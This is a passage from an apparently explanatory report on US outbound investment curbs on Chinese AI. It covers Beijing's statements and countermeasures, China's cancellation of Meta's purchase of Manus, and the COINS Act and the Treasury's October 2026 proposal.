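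American money has not disappeared, however. The Treasury's roughly 100 notifications average about 57 a year, which matches the yearly average in CSET's count, but the two are not equivalent because the notifications include chips and several investors may report the same deal. Americans can also still buy listed shares. In 2025 one US-listed fund of Chinese technology stocks more than doubled to almost $3 billion, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange with a news service.

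Chinese investors filled more of the gap than investors from other countries did. Valerie Kor of the data company Preqin said technology corporations and state-backed funds stepped in. Overseas money fell from roughly half of Chinese startup funding in 2018 to just over 10% in the first eight months of 2025, according to KrASIA's *Beijing takes the reins of dollar-starved unicorns*. In May 2026 Lazarus reported that a state chip fund was leading DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

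Chinese AI companies also did not run short of capital for long. They raised about $12.7 billion in the first half of 2026, 3.6 times the total for all of 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Startup funding in Greater China in H1 surpasses all of 2025*. Some foreign money may also be returning. MEXC reports that foreign-currency deals across all Chinese industries more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to 210. But Chinese-run funds also invest in dollars, so that figure does not show whether investors from Europe, the Gulf or elsewhere replaced Americans.

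## Has China acted on its warning, and where do the two sides stand now?

China does not appear to have retaliated against the final rule. In October 2024 the Commerce Ministry reserved the right to take measures, and it has since announced several rounds of countermeasures against the United States, but it tied none of them to the rule. Over the same period, Beijing tightened its own control over American investment in Chinese AI, most visibly by cancelling Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus.

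### What the ministry has said since 2023

The ministry first objected in February 2023, before Washington had issued anything, when its spokesperson Shu Jueting responded to press reports that the United States planned to limit investment in Chinese technology. Shu said that interfering in companies' normal business decisions undermines market rules and would do no good for China, the United States or the world (China Daily, *Commerce Ministry criticizes rumored US investment curbs*, 2023). The ministry has since made five more statements.

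| Date | What the ministry was answering | Warning | Appeal to the presidents' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | Press reports of planned curbs | None reported | No |
| 10 August 2023 | Executive Order 14105 | Reserves the right to take measures | No |
| 24 June 2024 | Draft of the final rule | Reserves the right to take measures | Yes |
| 30 October 2024 | Final rule | Reserves the right to take measures | No |
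| 22 February 2025 | "America First Investment Policy" memorandum | Will take "necessary measures" | No |
| 24 October 2026 | October 2026 proposal | Reserves the right to take measures | Yes |

The table has no entry for December 2025, when Congress passed the COINS Act, because the ministry does not seem to have issued a separate statement on it.

Much of the language is standard. The complaint that Washington stretches the idea of national security recurs from June 2024 onward. The phrase "typical non-market practice" and the warning that American firms will lose the Chinese market reappear almost unchanged in February 2025, in Xinhua's *Commerce ministry* (2025).

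In 2026 the ministry appealed to a consensus between the two presidents, as it had in June 2024 but not in its October 2024 statement. In June 2024 it said that the draft rule contradicted what Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in San Francisco, China Daily reported, and it contrasted the draft with American assurances that the United States did not want to "decouple" from China. The 2026 appeal refers to a consensus between Trump and Xi, who had met twice in the previous six months, according to *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The ministry did not say which part of that consensus the Treasury's proposal broke.

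In 2026, China added an appeal to investors to its response. The spokesperson said that investing in China is "investing in the future" and praised the country's "super-large market", according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). Six months earlier, Beijing had reportedly told three AI developers to get clearance before accepting American capital.

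Small differences in the English wording of the warnings mean little. China Daily reported that in June 2024 the ministry reserved the right to take "corresponding measures", while South China Morning Post's *China contemplates ‘countermeasures’ after US takes steps to curb outbound tech* (2024) used "countermeasures" for the same statement. The firmer wording of February 2025 is a real change, but it can't be attributed to the outbound curbs alone. The US memorandum it responded to also promised tighter reviews of Chinese investment in the United States, and the ministry complained about those too.

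The ministry had used the firmer wording on 2 December 2024, when the US Commerce Department tightened controls on chip exports and added 136 Chinese entities to its Entity List. The spokesperson said China "will take necessary measures" (Longport, *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions*, 2024). The next day the ministry banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The February 2025 statement does not seem to have led to any measure that the ministry linked to the memorandum.

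### Countermeasures and their stated causes

On 2 January 2025, the day the final rule took effect, the ministry put 28 American entities on its export control list and ten companies on its "unreliable entity" list. It did not mention the investment rule in either announcement, and it said it listed the ten companies because of arms sales to Taiwan. The timing alone does not show that China was retaliating against the rule.

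In 2026 the ministry twice said which US actions it was responding to. On 22 June it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten US entities, including the company Aveox, and the Finance Ministry barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. Three days later a spokesperson for the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) told reporters that this was a response to Washington's addition of Chinese firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", and that all the American targets did military-related business.

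The second case came on 5 August. MOFCOM complained that the Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese drones, routers, testing laboratories, submarine cables and other products and services. It also complained that the Department of Homeland Security had put more than 40 Chinese entities on a forced-labour list on 31 July, one day after the two countries' trade negotiators held a video call. China responded with these measures:

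- It tightened controls on exports of drones, drone parts and drone technology to the United States.
- It suspended follow-up factory inspections by US-based bodies under its compulsory product-certification scheme.
- It put Compliance Testing LLC and six other American entities on its list of countermeasure targets.
- It opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers.

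The ministry is willing to say what prompted its countermeasures, but it has not named the final rule as a cause. That is fairly good evidence that it does not regard any of them as a response to the rule. Officials could still have responded quietly, for instance by delaying a licence, and outsiders would not know.

China has probably held back partly because it has no convenient matching response. Some of its August measures matched American ones in kind, such as drone controls in response to drone restrictions. The equivalent response to an outbound investment rule would be to stop Chinese companies from investing in American AI, but Washington already discourages that investment. Punishing American investors in China would drive away money the ministry says it wants.

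The August statement also warned of "further countermeasures" if the United States introduced new restrictions on China. When the Treasury published its proposal eleven weeks later, in October 2026, the ministry only reserved the right to respond. The proposal did not yet restrict anyone, and the two governments had a trade truce to protect. They had agreed in 2025 to ease their trade conflict while they negotiated, and in September 2026 they extended the arrangement into January, according to Wiseman and Tang.

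### Manus and the American investors

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks, such as researching a subject or building a website, with little supervision. Both governments took an interest in American investment in the company, for nearly opposite reasons.

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in 2022, developed an early version of Manus, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Chambers' legal analysis *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*. A Singapore company with a similar name later operated the product. In spring 2025 the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board. Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore that summer.

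The account of the American inquiry comes from a single report, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Two unnamed people told Semafor that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the final rule covered its investment in Manus. The Treasury and Benchmark declined to comment. Benchmark's lawyers had advised that it did not have to report the deal.

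They argued first that Manus did not develop AI because it was a "wrapper", a company that builds a product on other companies' models. Manus used models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and fine-tuned only some of them. The fine-tuning weakens the argument, because Manus was building a commercial product and the rule's exception for fine-tuning does not cover those. Benchmark could have answered that the changes were minor, or that the computation Anthropic and Alibaba had used to train their models should not count as Manus's. The Treasury has left open whether it counts.

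The lawyers also said Manus was not really a Chinese company, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. But under the rule, a foreign address alone doesn't determine whether a company counts as Chinese. Chambers reports that the founder, Xiao Hong, held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. Without the full ownership and accounts of the Cayman parent, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers were right.

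The Treasury has not announced a result. The penalty it imposed on Amidi in July 2026 was the programme's first, so it had not fined Benchmark before then. Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury "struggled" to justify its review after Manus moved to Singapore, but the Semafor article it links to predates the move and reports only that the Treasury had sent its inquiry and that Benchmark had not yet replied.

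### China cancels the sale to Meta

On 29 December 2025, Manus announced it was joining Meta, the owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said no Chinese owners would remain and Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

On those terms, the American rule probably allowed the purchase, because Meta was ending Chinese ownership of a Chinese-founded company. The rule exempts deals in which an American buyer acquires every Chinese-held interest and the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.

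That presumably worried Beijing. On 8 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would work with other departments to check the sale against Chinese rules on export control, technology transfer, outbound investment, data transfer and cross-border acquisitions. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. The announcement is one sentence long in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), and it gives no reasons and does not name Meta. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

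*The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed use of the Chinese review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it is not obvious how Chinese law applied. Chambers points to the Foreign Investment Law, which covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly". The announcement refers to the "Manus acquisition project" rather than to shares in a particular company. Chambers infers that officials considered the technology and team as a whole and found that they had begun in China. This is plausible, but officials have not confirmed it. Chinese law also rules out any appeal to officials or a court.

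The planning agency and the Commerce Ministry lead these reviews together, the Beijing lawyer Zhou explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026). The Commerce Ministry, which accuses Washington of stretching national security, therefore helps run the system that cancelled a completed sale on national security grounds without explaining why. Under the same review rules, a foreign investor must file before taking control of a Chinese company in a field such as key technologies or important internet services. "Control" can include a stake of less than half if it gives the investor real influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. A minority stake with a board seat, like Benchmark's, could conceivably qualify.

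Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the ban "mirrors" American export controls and investment curbs. His comparison doesn't show that China acted in retaliation. Zhou suggests other motives: keeping AI technology in China, protecting data, stopping companies from escaping Chinese rules by moving to Singapore, and denying an American rival a strategic asset. These motives fit what is known about the deal, but they too are a lawyer's inferences.

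Zhou also describes the deal as exposed to scrutiny from both governments. Each government did examine one of Manus's American deals, but Washington isn't known to have objected to the sale to Meta.

The parties then had to undo the sale. In July the Chinese technology group Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder (Dina, 2026, *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*). In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete data that some of them had generated since the day Meta bought it (China Daily, 2026, *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*). Those users had one day to back up their data and lost access for about two days. It is harder to remove whatever Meta's engineers learned in the months when Meta owned the company.

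On 8 October Manus's parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million. The Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, joined by Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia's Chinese arm) and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Benchmark is not among the named investors. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, identifies the parent as the Beijing company. If that is right, ownership has moved back from Singapore to China.

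Manus kept growing during the dispute. AsiaOne cites a June report that its annualised revenue had reached about $500 million, five times the level when Meta bought it. Chinese investors were ready to replace Meta's money, so the ban did less harm to Beijing's interests than it would have if the company had depended on foreign funding.

### From executive order to statute

American policy moved slowly at first. President Trump ordered a review of the investment programme soon after taking office, with recommendations due by 1 April 2025. More than six months after that date, the Treasury had neither reported to Congress nor proposed new rules, according to a letter to the Treasury published by the Senate Banking Committee.

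Congress then passed the COINS Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, which gave the programme a basis in the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump therefore can't simply trade the whole programme away in talks with Xi, because only Congress can repeal a statute, whereas a president can revoke an executive order alone. The Treasury still has room to make the details stricter or looser.

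The Act names five fields: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. The Treasury may add others after consulting Congress and the public. In October 2026, it proposed adding biotechnology, according to its press release, republished as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026).

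Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to start with reporting requirements for biotechnology, so that officials could learn about the risks before banning much. The draft would instead prohibit investment in a wide range of biotechnology, including gene sequencing, laboratory automation, brain-computer interfaces and biological systems for making drugs or biofuels, mostly without technical thresholds. In semiconductors, it would ban investment in radiation-hardened chips, optical components for data centres and the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

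The draft's broader definition of a Chinese company matters more in practice than the five countries that the Act adds. The draft would cover a business anywhere in the world if a Chinese citizen, company or government body can direct its management, through shares, a contract or some other means. The location of a company's main activities would also count, wherever its official headquarters are. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid another case like Manus. Benchmark's lawyers would probably lose both of their arguments under the draft, because its definition of AI includes agent software and a Chinese founder was running Manus.

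The draft would also add the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", along with their affiliates and subsidiaries, to the blacklists that turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one. Adding a company to the Pentagon's list would then also close it to many American investors. China's June countermeasures were a response to additions to this list before they had that effect, so this part of the proposal may be more likely than the rest to provoke Beijing again.

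Americans who run foreign companies already may not direct deals that the rule would prohibit for Americans. The draft would also require them to report to the Treasury any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. A European drug company might respond by keeping its American executives out of all Chinese deals.

One provision loosens the regime. The $50,000 floor would spare very small stakes, but few venture capital deals.

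### What applies today

The proposal does not bind investors yet. On 5 December 2026 they still had to follow the final rule, and the comment period on the proposal had two days left. Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal was "just the first step in a fairly long process".

The US Treasury also proposes to keep the final rule in force for activity that took place under it, so investors could not escape it by waiting for its replacement. If an American bought a notifiable stake in November 2026 and did not report it, the Treasury could still impose a penalty under the final rule after the new one takes effect.

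An American investor in Chinese AI must now consider Chinese law as well. A deal that gives the investor control may need a security filing in Beijing before it closes, and the company may need official clearance to accept any American money. Since the Manus case, a holding company in Singapore offers little protection from either requirement. The ministry has not announced any countermeasure to the October 2026 proposal. The trade truce is due to expire in January, before the Treasury's March deadline for a final text.
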